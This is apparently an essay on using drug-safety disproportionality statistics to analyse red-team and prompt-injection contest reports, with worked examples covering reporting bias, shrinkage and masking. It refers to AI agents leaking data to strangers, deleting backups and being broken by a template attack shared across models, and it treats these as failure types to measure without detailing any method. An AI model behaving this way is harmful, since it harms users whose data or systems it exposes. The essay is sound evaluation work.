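New AI models face red teamers who already know what works. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it. Prizes for being the first to break a model can also attract extra effort. GPT-5.1 joined the 2026 competition at the start of the second main wave, so the fairest comparison is with other models' results from that wave only.

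### Prizes and hidden model names

In drug safety, a small share of reports come from people who may gain from them. Lawyers submit 2.5% of the reports in FAERS, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that cancers of the digestive system had become a larger share of lawyers' reports since 2015, possibly because of lawsuits over heartburn drugs. In a red team contest, almost everyone has something to gain from a report. A prize for the total number of successes rewards people for repeating an easy attack, and a public leaderboard encourages them to keep going after they have stopped learning anything new.

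A model's reputation also affects how much testing it gets, since people may choose one they expect to be weak or one that would be impressive to break. The organisers of the 2026 competition therefore gave the 13 models random names, different for each participant, and listed them alphabetically by those names. The default was the first model on the list, so it was effectively random too.

This seems to have spread participants fairly evenly across models. Most models had similar numbers of attackers, but Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. Participants could see which model was failing and were free to switch. Attacks on Gemini succeeded 17 times as often per attempt as attacks on Opus, which works out to roughly 28 times as many successes because Gemini also received more attempts. Someone who had only the successful reports would see the 28-fold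 difference.

### When a few contributors dominate

Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the attack success rate against a model and the number of people who attacked it, and concluded that the differences in robustness reflect the models rather than uneven attention. But the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of activity, or about 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for each of the others. The comparison between models therefore depends mostly on how those 50 people divided their time.

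A better check is to give every model the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues re-ran 2,679 successful attacks, or 2,449 for models that could not process images. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust, failing on 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, failed on 45%, less often than Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). The attacks were drawn unevenly, however, with 344 taken from successes against Gemini and only 44 from successes against Opus.

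A few sources can also skew collections of public reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 disclosed events involving AI agents. In 336 of them, an agent based on generative AI had taken the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) caused real harm. The rest were mostly demonstrations that harm was possible. One security blog supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved real harm. The share that caused real harm rises to 31% without that blog and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

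These percentages depend largely on how events became public. Researchers' demonstrations and disclosures to vendors account for 285 of the 487 records but only five cases of real harm. The percentages also don't measure how dangerous agents are, because the registry has no count of agents in use.

Kumar and colleagues also show how to include this dependence in the margin of error. An ordinary 95% interval for the 24% runs from 20% to 29%. They then drew sources at random with replacement, kept each source's records together, and recalculated the percentage, repeating this 10,000 times. The resulting interval was wider, from 15% to 38%. Red team analysts can do the same by using reporter codes to resample people instead of individual reports.

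### Recruitment by place, language and skill

Red teamers can only report what they recognise as a failure. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India (Karnataka and Punjab) to test image generators. Participants submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and harmful images. The researchers compared these with submissions to Adversarial Nibbler, an open online challenge that used the same submission form and had an estimated 57% of its participants in North America.

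Only 83 prompts appeared in both collections. Each regional collection contained 25 to 55 languages, compared with 21 in the online challenge. Stereotypes and bias were the most common type of harm, and sexually explicit images were rare. Religion was targeted more often in the Indian data, while the Nigerian data contained more hate and harassment.

Some of the failures would be hard for an outsider to spot. When a participant in Karnataka asked for a picture of children greeting their elders with respect, the model showed a handshake instead of a child touching an elder's feet. Some Nigerian participants considered a picture of a cat's eye harmful because cats are locally associated with witchcraft.

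These results show that the local programme changed what people found, but they don't show that location alone was responsible. Each regional collection had about twice as many distinct prompts as the online challenge, which would tend to bring in more languages. Participants also attended workshops, and the researchers encouraged them to draw on their surroundings. Participants in Ghana and Nigeria were paid per prompt, while those in India had weekly quotas and fixed pay, so differences between countries may partly reflect how participants were paid.

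In the online challenge, 74% of prompts contained a culturally specific reference, compared with 58% of the regional prompts. The online references were more often about art, while the regional prompts contained more about food, places and rituals. Much of the difference between the online and regional data came from a single submitter. It is hard to check whether one submitter had a similar effect on the Karnataka data, because 58% of those records no longer have submitter codes.

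Recruiting for skill also narrows a pool. The 2024 CAMLIS exercise hand-picked top scorers, so its results reflect what strong attackers can do.

### Reports that AI writes in bulk

*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the invalid reports sent to the bug bounty of cURL, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. By mid-2025, about 20% of submissions were low-quality AI-generated reports, and only about 5% of all submissions were valid. The other 75% were also invalid, so AI was not necessarily the whole problem. In January 2026 the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the bounty to remove the incentive for poorly supported reports.

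Clear writing used to suggest careful work, but a language model can now write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. In a red team pool, someone could use one to invent a transcript, or to reword a known attack a hundred times and submit each version from a different account. Those reports would look like a hundred independent discoveries.

AI agents also find real flaws, so rejecting every report that AI helped to write would be a mistake. Ding and colleagues recommend checking whether a claim is true instead of trying to detect who or what wrote it. For a red team report, that means re-running the prompt. Contest platforms that record transcripts themselves also prevent people from submitting invented ones. Asking reporters which AI tools they used would help too, since fifty people using the same tool may all miss the same failures.

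### Remedies and the biases they leave

A log of every attempt provides a denominator and shows where participants spent their effort. Judges should also examine a random sample of the attempts that participants never submitted, to estimate how many failures went unreported. The 2026 competition had about 204,000 unsubmitted attempts. If judges checked 1,000 of them and found 10 failures, that would suggest about 2,000 unreported failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,000 to 3,700.

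Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, used a similar approach for eye medicines, comparing voluntary reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the side effects that an active study found per 10,000 doses used. Neither method finds failures in areas that nobody tested.

Organisers can also assign some testers to models and failure types at random, which prevents them from choosing easy targets or avoiding unpaid categories. But if 50 people do most of the testing and each is assigned to one of 13 models, each model gets only about four of them, so one exceptional attacker could still distort the result. It is better for each tester to attack every model the same number of times, in random order because people improve with practice. Participants may still copy one another, and random assignment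 cannot add languages or skills that nobody in the group has.

Capping or weighting contributions limits the influence of prolific people. In an invented example, one expert makes 4,000 attempts on a model and succeeds in 10% of them. Forty other people make 100 attempts each and succeed in 1%.

| Method | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count every attempt | 440 / 8,000 | 5.5% |
| Use at most 200 attempts per person | 60 / 4,200 | 1.4% |
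| Average each person's rate | (10% + 40 × 1%) / 41 | 1.2% |

The last two rates are closer to what a typical participant achieved. Analysts should still publish the expert's 10% separately, because a real attacker may be just as skilled. If they cap each person's attempts, they should select the attempts at random, since the first 200 may come before the expert found the method that worked. A cap fails if one person has several accounts. Averaging each person's rate gives someone with two attempts as much influence as someone with 2,000.

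Recording incentives lets analysts compare reports collected under similar incentives, though it doesn't remove any bias. The record should include the payment for each category, how the leaderboard worked, what evidence a claim needed and when any of these changed. The 2024 event on OLMo required statistical evidence, so its reports are not equivalent to those from a contest that accepted single examples. Even with a complete record, analysts cannot tell what participants would have found under different rules.

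Finally, organisers can run a small representative test alongside the contest. They could invite a random sample of a product's users, pay them a fixed amount and have judges check every conversation. Comparing the results with the main pool would show which common failures are over-reported or missed in the contest. The sample would still leave out people who decline to take part, and it would miss most rare failures. If 300 people had ten conversations each, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have only a 26% chance of appearing. For rare failures, analysts still have to rely on the biased pool, but they can calculate how unequal the reporting would have to be to explain a difference between two models.

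## Disproportionality statistics, with a worked example

Suppose a regulator has received 300 reports of liver injury for one painkiller and 20 for another. The first drug may be more dangerous, or it may have fifteen times as many users. Regulators seldom know how many people take a drug worldwide, so they compare shares of reports. If liver injury makes up 6% of the reports about the first painkiller and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, regulators have a reason to investigate. Researchers call this imbalance disproportionality. In a red team pool, it means a failure type makes up a larger share of one model's reports than of the other models' reports.

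### What comparing shares corrects for

The number of reports of one failure type in one model depends on three quantities:

reports = attempts × failure rate per attempt × fraction of failures that people report

If red teamers try one model twice as often as the rest, all its counts double, but each failure type's share of its reports stays the same. The shares also stay the same if people report every kind of failure in that model twice as readily, perhaps because it is famous. Norén (2005), in *Statistical methods for large scale exploratory analysis of post-marketing drug safety data*, gives drug safety equivalents, such as legal duties to report and the time a drug has been on sale. A failure type that people report eagerly for every model, such as a data leak that earns a prize, also has little effect on comparisons between models, because its share rises for every model.

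Comparing shares does not correct for anything that affects only one combination of model and failure type. Norén mentions press coverage of one drug's link to one side effect, and a health professional who sends several reports of the same reaction. A red team pool has the same problem if a trick for one chatbot spreads online or if one person submits a successful template many times.

The reports about other drugs also have to be a sensible baseline. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) assumes that they cover a diverse selection of products, most of which are unrelated to the event. That assumption is safer for the WHO database, which already contained over 14,000 drug substances in 2005, than for a contest with 13 language models.

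### The two-by-two table and its two ratios

Suppose a pool holds 10,000 reports, of which 1,000 are about model B. Thirty of those 1,000 describe one failure type, such as sending data to an address the user had not supplied. Of the 9,000 reports about other models, 120 describe the same failure type.

| | This failure type | All other failure types | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model B | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
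| Other models | c = 120 | d = 8,880 | 9,000 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides model B's share by the other models' share:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 3.00% / 1.33% = 2.25

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed it on the British database of side-effect reports. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

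ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = ad / bc = (30 × 8,880) / (970 × 120) = 2.29

The PRR and ROR are close here because the failure type is rare. If it made up 60% of model B's reports and 40% of the other models', the PRR would be 1.5 and the ROR 2.25.

Analysts should check which proportions a paper compares when it calculates the PRR. In red team terms, Tan and colleagues divide model B's share of the reports about this failure type (30 of 150) by its share of all other reports (970 of 9,850). That gives a PRR of 2.03 instead of 2.25. The ROR is 2.29 either way.

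The ROR is also the amount of reporting bias needed to explain the difference. If the models all had the same mix of failures, people would have to report this failure type, relative to other failures, 2.29 times as readily for model B as for the other models. A bias that large is plausible if one exercise offered a large bonus for this failure and tested mostly model B, but much less so if every participant had the same rules and didn't know which model they were attacking.

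Both ratios come with a margin of error. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of a severe form of muscle breakdown, gives the usual 95% confidence interval for the ROR:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

For model B, this interval runs from 1.53 to 3.43, and the corresponding interval for the PRR runs from 1.52 to 3.34. The term 1/a contributes most of the uncertainty, so collecting thousands more reports about the other models would barely narrow the interval.

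Analysts often add a chi-squared test, which compares all four cells with the counts they would expect if model and failure type were unrelated. Failure reports of this type make up 1.5% of the pool, so the expected count for model B is 15. The expected counts for the other cells are 985, 135 and 8,865, and each observed count differs from its expected count by 15:

χ² = 15²/15 + 15²/985 + 15²/135 + 15²/8,865 = 16.9

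A value of 3.84 or more would occur in about 5% of tables with no real association. This calculation assumes that the 10,000 reports are independent, which is doubtful for a red team pool.

### The information component

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses a measure called the information component (IC). Bate, Lindquist and Edwards (1998), in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, introduced it for screening the WHO database. It starts from the observed count O, which is 30, and the expected count E:

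E = (reports about model B × reports of this failure type) / all reports = (1,000 × 150) / 10,000 = 15

The version now in common use, which Norén, Hopstadius and Bate published in 2013, adds a half to both counts and takes the logarithm to base 2:

IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5 / 15.5) = 0.98

An IC of 0 means exactly as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many and −1 about half as many. Analysts usually judge the lower end of its 95% interval, which they write as IC₀₂₅. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a 2026 study of an eye medicine, uses this approximation:

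IC₀₂₅ ≈ IC − 3.3 × (O + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2 × (O + 0.5)^(−3/2)

For model B, the lower limit is 0.98 − 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.37. This is above zero, so by the usual rule the combination is a signal. The approximation is slightly cautious here. *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression...*, a paper on a severe reaction to antipsychotic drugs, gives an exact method for the same kind of ratio, which produces a limit of 0.41 for model B.

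The IC has found real side effects. Norén applied it retrospectively to the blood pressure drug captopril and coughing, a link well known since 1986, and cites earlier work showing that the IC would have highlighted it in 1981. According to *Bayesian confidence propagation neural network* (2007), routine screening also pointed to glaucoma in people taking the epilepsy drug topiramate, and to withdrawal symptoms in newborns whose mothers had taken certain antidepressants, before either link was established.

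The IC's expected count includes the reports about model B itself, whereas the PRR compares model B only with the other models. This makes little difference in a database with thousands of drugs, but it matters in a red teaming pool with only a few models. Suppose a pool has two models with the same number of reports about each, and model B has 90 reports of a failure type while the other model has 10. The PRR is 9, but the expected count is 50, so O/E is only 1.8. Even if model B had all 100 reports, O/E would be only 2. Norén notes this weakness and suggests also reporting the log of the odds ratio. An organiser with only a few models should therefore use the IC's lower limit to decide whether the evidence is solid, and the ROR to describe how large the difference is.

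### Shrinkage, or what to do with a single report

Most combinations of drug and side effect have very few reports. In the WHO database that Norén studied, the roughly 600,000 pairs with any reports had a median of 2, and only 15% had more than 10. A red team pool with narrow failure types will also have many nearly empty cells.

Ratios are unreliable in cells with very small expected counts. Suppose a failure type is so rare, and a model so seldom tested, that the expected count is 0.01. A single report then gives a ratio of 100, which would probably put the pair at the top of any ranking, even though the report may be a coding mistake. Norén describes a new drug with only two reports, one of which mentions a common side effect, against an expected count of 0.07. Even the 95% confidence interval of the odds ratio excludes "no difference", because its formula relies on an approximation that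 fails for such small counts. A regulator who used that interval alone would have to investigate new drugs on the basis of single reports.

Shrinkage avoids this by pulling a ratio based on few reports towards "no difference". The IC shrinks ratios by adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts. This hardly changes 30/15, but it reduces 1/0.01, which is 100, to 1.5/0.51, or about 3. The lower limit then subtracts a large amount for uncertainty.

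| Observed (O) | Expected (E) | O/E | IC | Lower limit of IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.56 | −2.23 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 100 | 2.72 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 4.13 | 3.05 |
| 30 | 15 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 150 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The first three rows have the same raw ratio, but the lower limit rises from far below zero to far above it as the number of reports grows. Under this formula, one or two reports can never produce a signal, however small the expected count. Three reports can produce one only if the expected count is below about 0.33.

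Shrinkage can cause a real and serious failure to be missed when only one report describes it. Someone should therefore read every report of a failure such as an agent deleting a company's backups, regardless of the IC. The statistic is for finding patterns among reports that nobody has time to read individually.

### DuMouchel's empirical Bayes score

The half added in the IC is a fixed choice. For an earlier version of the formula, Norén suggests adjusting the equivalent constant for databases of a different size or kind. William DuMouchel's method, from *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), instead uses the data to set the amount of shrinkage. DuMouchel designed it for tables with millions of cells, most of which contain 0 or 1.

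It treats each observed count as random around λ × E, where λ is the true ratio for that combination of drug and event:

O ~ Poisson(λE)

The method assumes that the λ values for all combinations come from one distribution, a mixture of two gamma distributions, which are flexible curves for positive numbers. It fits the mixture's five parameters to the whole table, then combines the fitted mixture with each cell's count to get a distribution of plausible values for that cell's λ. The cell's score is the geometric mean of this distribution, called the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM). EB05 and EB95 are the ends of the distribution's 90% interval.

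A simplified version with a single gamma distribution centred on 1 shows how the fitted parameters control shrinkage. The average estimate of λ becomes (O + k) / (E + k), where k is large if most of the ratios in the table lie close to 1. With k = 0.5, this is the ratio inside the IC. If the fit gives k = 4, Model B's ratio shrinks from 2.00 to 34/19, or 1.79, and the single report's ratio shrinks from 100 to 5/4.01, or 1.25.

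The FDA has used DuMouchel's method routinely for drugs. *Data Mining at FDA*, by Duggirala, Tonning and colleagues, shows that a raw ratio of 10,000 based on one report gets a score close to 1, while a raw ratio of around 10 based on about 20 reports can score above 5. The paper also reports that the method on its own detected an excess of fever-related seizures in young children after a flu vaccine in the 2010–11 season.

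Another of their examples is closer to comparing AI models. For over 60 years, doctors had treated overactive thyroids in children with either propylthiouracil or methimazole, as if the two were interchangeable. Among patients aged 17 or under, propylthiouracil had strong signals for several kinds of severe liver injury and methimazole did not. The comparison is persuasive because doctors gave both drugs to similar patients for the same disease. Comparing two language models would be similarly fair if red teamers attacked both in the same email assistant scenario.

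Organisers can calculate the EBGM, its interval and the PRR with *openEBGM* (Canida and Ihrie, 2017), free software for the statistical language R. It is harder to tell whether a pool is large enough for the EBGM. In 2014 the FDA was routinely using the method on a database of 40,500 reports about food, cosmetics and dietary supplements, fewer than the 67,634 submissions in the 2026 prompt injection competition. But a contest with 13 models and 50 failure types has only 650 cells from which to estimate five parameters, so the IC is the simpler choice for a pool of that shape.

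Another variant shrinks the estimate for a sparse cell towards those for related cells. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) calculates the IC for one side effect partly from data on side effects whose names have similar meanings. It compares this method with ordinary IC analysis and with equal borrowing from every term in the same MedDRA group. In red teaming, three reports that a model invented court cases could gain support from twenty reports that it invented journal articles. Analysts could then keep their failure types narrow without losing as much statistical power, but they would still have to check that similar words describe similar failures.

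### Thresholds and how many signals they produce

Each of these statistics needs a rule for deciding when to investigate. Evans and colleagues required at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. The usual rule for the IC is a lower limit above 0. Recent studies often combine measures or add stricter conditions. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* (2026) calls a signal high-confidence only if it passes all four tests it applies. The table applies five published rules to model B's 30 reports.

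| Rule | Result for model B |
|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues: at least 3 reports, PRR at least 2, χ² at least 4 | Signal |
| Panajotovikj and Mestres: at least 5 reports, lower limit of PRR above 1 | Signal |
| *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*: at least 3 reports, lower limit of ROR above 1 or of IC above 0 | Signal |
| *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders*: ROR at least 3 with lower limit above 1; PRR at least 3 with χ² at least 4; lower limit of IC above 0; EB05 above 2 | Passes only the IC test |
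| *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*: more than 100 reports, lower limit of ROR above 1, corrected p-value below 0.01 | No signal |

Model B fails the EB05 test because its O/E ratio is exactly 2 before any shrinkage, so the lower end of the shrunken interval has to be below 2. It fails the last rule because it has only 30 reports. That rule suits a database of 20 million reports, but it would exclude almost every failure type in a red team pool.

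The European Medicines Agency concludes that the choice of thresholds affects performance much more than the choice of statistic. It recommends limiting false alarms by requiring more reports instead of a higher ratio. Ratios calculated from reports tend to rise with the size of the risk found in formal studies, so requiring a large ratio could miss a real but moderate risk. In red teaming, it would make sense to also require a minimum number of distinct reporters.

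Few signals turn out to be discoveries. Evans and colleagues applied their rule to 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports and got 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17%, or about 82, needed further evaluation. Bate and colleagues screened one quarterly update of the WHO database and found 1,004 drug-reaction combinations above their threshold. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of the 307 concerned new drugs. Twelve of the 53 did not appear in the standard reference works they checked.

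The large databases now produce far more signals than anyone could investigate. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 1.6 million signals in FAERS, or 21% of all drug–event pairs reported there, when they required at least five reports and a PRR whose lower limit exceeds 1. In VigiBase they found 1.2 million, or 16%. Assessors therefore need further filters, such as seriousness and whether the reaction is already on the label. Red team organisers could filter by potential harm and by whether the developer already knows about the weakness.

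Some signals are due to chance. A pool with 13 models and 100 failure types gives 1,300 comparisons. Even if no model differed from the others, a lower limit with a 2.5% error rate would produce up to about 32 false signals, though probably fewer, because shrinkage suppresses those in sparse cells. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Model B's chi-squared value of 16.9 has a p-value of about 0.00004, which becomes about 0.05 after correction, so the result is interesting but far from conclusive.

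Nobody appears to have published an analysis that applies the PRR, ROR, IC or EBGM to red team reports, so the thresholds in the table are untested in red teaming. The closest work on the AI side is probably *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), which develops a way to find groups of people that a system harms disproportionately. It compares groups of users rather than models, and uses statistical tests that update as reports arrive.

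Organisers can build one from an old pool by having testers re-run a sample of reports from every failure type and listing the weaknesses they confirm in particular models. The sample has to include failure types that no rule flagged, because otherwise the organisers can't find out what the rules miss. The European Medicines Agency advises every organisation to test its rules on its own database and recommends three measures: the share of real side effects that the rule finds, the share of its signals that are real, and how early the signals appear. Running each rule on the old red team reports would show how many of the confirmed weaknesses it finds and how many false alarms it raises.

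### When 22 reports come from one person

Suppose an analyst reads model B's 30 reports and finds that one red teamer submitted 22 of them, all variations on one template. If those 22 count as one report, model B has 9 reports of this failure type and 979 reports in total.

| | Every report counts | Template counts once |
|---|---|---|
| Model B's reports of this failure type | 30 of 1,000 | 9 of 979 |
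| PRR | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| ROR | 2.29 | 0.69 |
| Expected count | 15 | 12.7 |
| IC | 0.98 | −0.47 |
| Lower limit of IC | 0.37 | −1.61 |

The signal disappears, and this failure type now makes up a smaller share of model B's reports than of its rivals' reports. Removing just four of the surplus reports would be enough to bring the PRR below 2, and removing seven would bring the lower limit of the IC below 0. None of the formulas can detect this problem, because they all treat 30 reports from one person the same as 30 reports from 30 people.

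The analyst also has to check the other models' 120 reports for templates, because merging only the reports of the model under suspicion would make it look better than it is. If merging also reduces those 120 to 60, model B's PRR becomes 1.37. The lower limit of its IC is about −0.76, so there is still no signal, but the data no longer support the claim that model B does better than the other models.

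The template is still harmful even when it is counted only once. Analysts should publish both versions of the calculation and pass the template to the developer, who should fix the failure whatever the PRR is.

### When organisers have logged the attempts

Comparing shares is a substitute for comparing failure rates, and the two can give very different answers. Suppose judges have confirmed every report as a failure, and the organisers find a log of the attempts behind the original table, with 4,000 attempts on model B and 18,000 on the other models.

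| | Model B | Other models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures per attempt | 1,000 / 4,000 = 25% | 9,000 / 18,000 = 50% | 0.5 |
| This failure type per attempt | 30 / 4,000 = 0.75% | 120 / 18,000 = 0.67% | 1.125 |

The PRR is the second ratio divided by the first, or 1.125 / 0.5 = 2.25. Model B sends data to strangers only slightly more often than the other models do. This failure type makes up a large share of Model B's reports mainly because Model B fails half as often overall.

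The opposite error, missing a real difference between models, is worse. Attack success rates against Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 differed 17-fold in the 2026 competition, but if the two models' failures had the same mix of types, the PRR would be 1 for every type. The PRR only shows which types make up an unusually large share of a model's failures, so measuring how often the model fails requires a rate.

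The simplest way to use a log is to keep the IC and change the expected count. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* does this with DuMouchel's method. With only reports, researchers have to calculate expected counts from the overall share of each event. If seizures make up 1% of all diagnoses and a drug has 800 diagnoses, the expected number of seizures is 8. Health plan records show how many people took the drug and for how long, so researchers can use that instead. For model B, the other models' rate gives an expected count of 4,000 × 120 / 18,000, or 26.7. The IC falls from 0.98 to 0.17 and its lower limit falls to −0.44, so the signal disappears even before anyone checks for duplicates.

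Rates based on few attempts need shrinkage too. One failure in ten attempts is a rate of 10%, but so is 100 failures in 1,000, and the second is much better evidence of a weak model. A hierarchical model deals with this by estimating all the rates together. It assumes that they come from a common distribution, uses the data to estimate how widely they vary, and pulls each rate towards the average by an amount that depends on the number of attempts. With a beta distribution, which is a flexible curve for numbers between 0 and 1, the result is:

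estimated rate = (failures + α) / (attempts + α + β)

Suppose the fit to a pool gives α = 2 and β = 98, an average rate of 2%. One failure in ten attempts then gives an estimate of 3/110, or 2.7%, while 100 in 1,000 gives 102/1,100, or 9.3%.

The adjusted rates depend on what they are pulled towards. *Generalized Empirical Bayes Modeling via Frequentist Goodness of Fit* reanalyses tumour rates in 70 groups of laboratory rats. The standard beta distribution pulls every group towards a single average of about 14%. A more flexible version fits two clusters, around 3.4% and 15.6%, and pulls each group towards the nearer one. In a contest with a few experts and hundreds of beginners, success rates may well form two clusters, and an average between them would describe neither cluster.

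For a red team contest, the model should include the people as well as the AI systems. One suitable form is:

log[p / (1 − p)] = overall level + model + scenario + red teamer + (red teamer × model)

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Each term after the first raises or lowers the odds of success. The red teamer terms come from a common distribution, which limits how much one person with an extreme record can shift the estimate for a typical person. The last term allows for a red teamer who is unusually good at attacking one model.

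Suppose the person with the template made 200 of the 4,000 attempts on model B and succeeded in 22 of them, or 11%. Everyone else made 3,800 attempts and succeeded in 8, or 0.2%. The hierarchical model would attribute most of the difference to that person, so the analyst could keep all 22 successes without letting them dominate the comparison. If the same person also succeeded in about 11% of attempts on the other models, the explanation is probably skill, but if the template failed on all the other models, it has probably exposed a weakness specific to model B. If the person attacked only model B, the analyst can't tell which explanation is right, which is another reason to have each participant attack every model.

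The denominator should include only attempts that could have produced the failure. A data leak rate, for example, should exclude attempts to make a film guide reveal spoilers, because they don't test for leaks. The rate can still be too low if participants never submitted some failures.

Disproportionality remains useful for pools without a log, such as reports from a company's open web form or an incident database that collects from many sources. An organiser who has both kinds of data should analyse them separately. In a single table, the attempts from a logged contest, each with a verdict, would far outnumber the web reports, and the shares would mostly reflect what that contest paid people to look for.

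## Patterns that disproportionality misses or invents

Comparing shares of reports can show only how one model differs from the rest. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 reports about each of five models, and 30 of each model's reports describe an agent sending data to a stranger. Every model's PRR is 3% divided by 3%, or 1, so no rule flags the failure. The PRR would still be 1 if the failure made up 30% of each model's reports.

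### Weaknesses that many models share

This is the most serious limit for red teaming because developers use similar designs and training methods, and attacks often work on more than one model. The simulation template, for example, worked on nine models in the 2026 competition.

A weakness can escape detection even if some models don't have it. Suppose m models have the same number of reports, k of them share a weakness equally, and the rest never show it. Each affected model then has:

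PRR = (m − 1) / (k − 1)

With 13 models, the PRR is 12 if two models share the weakness, 2 if seven do, and 1.7 if eight do. A rule that requires a PRR of at least 2 would therefore miss any weakness that eight or more models share equally, however harmful it is.

Drug regulators have less trouble with this because their databases cover many unrelated products, but the problem returns when researchers compare a drug only with similar drugs. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compares drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another, and methylphenidate alone makes up 51.3% of the comparison pool. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis against FAERS reports about children in general. Methylphenidate still had no strong signal, so the narrower comparison had probably not hidden one.

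Red team organisers can likewise add an outside comparator, a system unlikely to share the suspected cause. For the data leak, this could be an agent that uses ordinary code to check every address before it sends anything. If 5 of 1,000 reports about that agent describe a leak, each of the five models has a PRR of 6 against it. The comparison is fair only if red teamers attacked the outside system in the same scenarios and for the same prizes.

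Older versions of the same models can serve as the comparison too. If leaks make up 3% of reports about the current versions and 0.5% of reports about last year's, either the models or something else, such as the contest rules, has changed. Testers can check by running the same prompts on both versions, if the old one is still available. Comparing versions won't reveal a weakness that language models have always had, such as inventing sources.

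Organisers who have a log of attempts can assess each model without comparing it with the others. They can set a limit in advance, such as one leak per 1,000 attempts in a fixed set of tests, and flag every model that exceeds it. If all five models leak data in 1% of attempts, organisers would flag all five, because that rate is ten times the limit.

Organisers should also list how many models each failure type affects. If a failure affects all five models in a pool, that suggests a common cause and deserves attention, even though every ratio is 1. But the count depends on how much each model was tested, so testers should run the known attacks on a model before listing it as unaffected.

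### A flood of reports about one model

Masking occurs when many reports of a failure in one model hide a real excess of reports of the same failure in another. Suppose 30 of model A's 1,000 reports describe a certain failure type, as do 60 of the 8,000 reports about eight other models. Then a trick for making a tenth model fail in this way spreads online, and people submit 1,000 reports about that model, 900 of which describe the failure.

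| | Model A | Comparison models | PRR | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the publicised model | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 60 of 8,000 (0.75%) | 4.0 | 1.54 |
| With the publicised model | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 960 of 9,000 (10.7%) | 0.28 | −1.71 |

Model A behaves exactly as before, but it now appears to have unusually few failures of this type.

Masking can delay the discovery of a real pattern by years. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, looked at VigiBase reports of severe muscle breakdown in people taking the antidepressant venlafaxine. Statins, a well-known cause of this condition, account for 43% of all reports of it. Excluding the statin reports made the excess for venlafaxine visible in 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected, instead of in 2010.

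More recently, COVID-19 vaccines produced another flood of reports. Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023), in *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, recalculated the ROR for 52 signals in EudraVigilance without the reports about these vaccines. Five drug–event pairs rose above the threshold. For heavy menstrual bleeding with caplacizumab, a drug for a rare clotting disorder, the lower limit of the ROR rose from 0.98 to 3.47. For one pair it fell from 1.14 to 0.94, so the vaccine reports had pushed that pair over the threshold.

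A red team pool can produce false signals in the same way. Suppose a failure type makes up 3% of the reports about each of nine models, with 1,000 reports per model. Each model has a PRR of 1. Now suppose the pool gains 8,000 reports about a popular chatbot that people tested for something else, none of which describe this failure. For each of the original nine models, the failure's share of the comparison reports falls to 240 of 16,000, or 1.5%, and the PRR rises to 2. Each would also have a chi-squared value of about 14 and so meet the criteria of Evans and colleagues.

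Severe masking seems to be rare in large drug databases. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) examined almost 50,000 drug–event pairs. In EudraVigilance, other products masked about 60% of them to some degree, but the effect was important in only 0.003%, mainly for rarely reported events. Even so, removing the product with the strongest masking effect revealed 974 new statistical signals, probably because a small change is enough to move pairs just below the threshold over it. A contest with 13 models is much more vulnerable to masking, since one model can easily supply most of the reports of a failure type.

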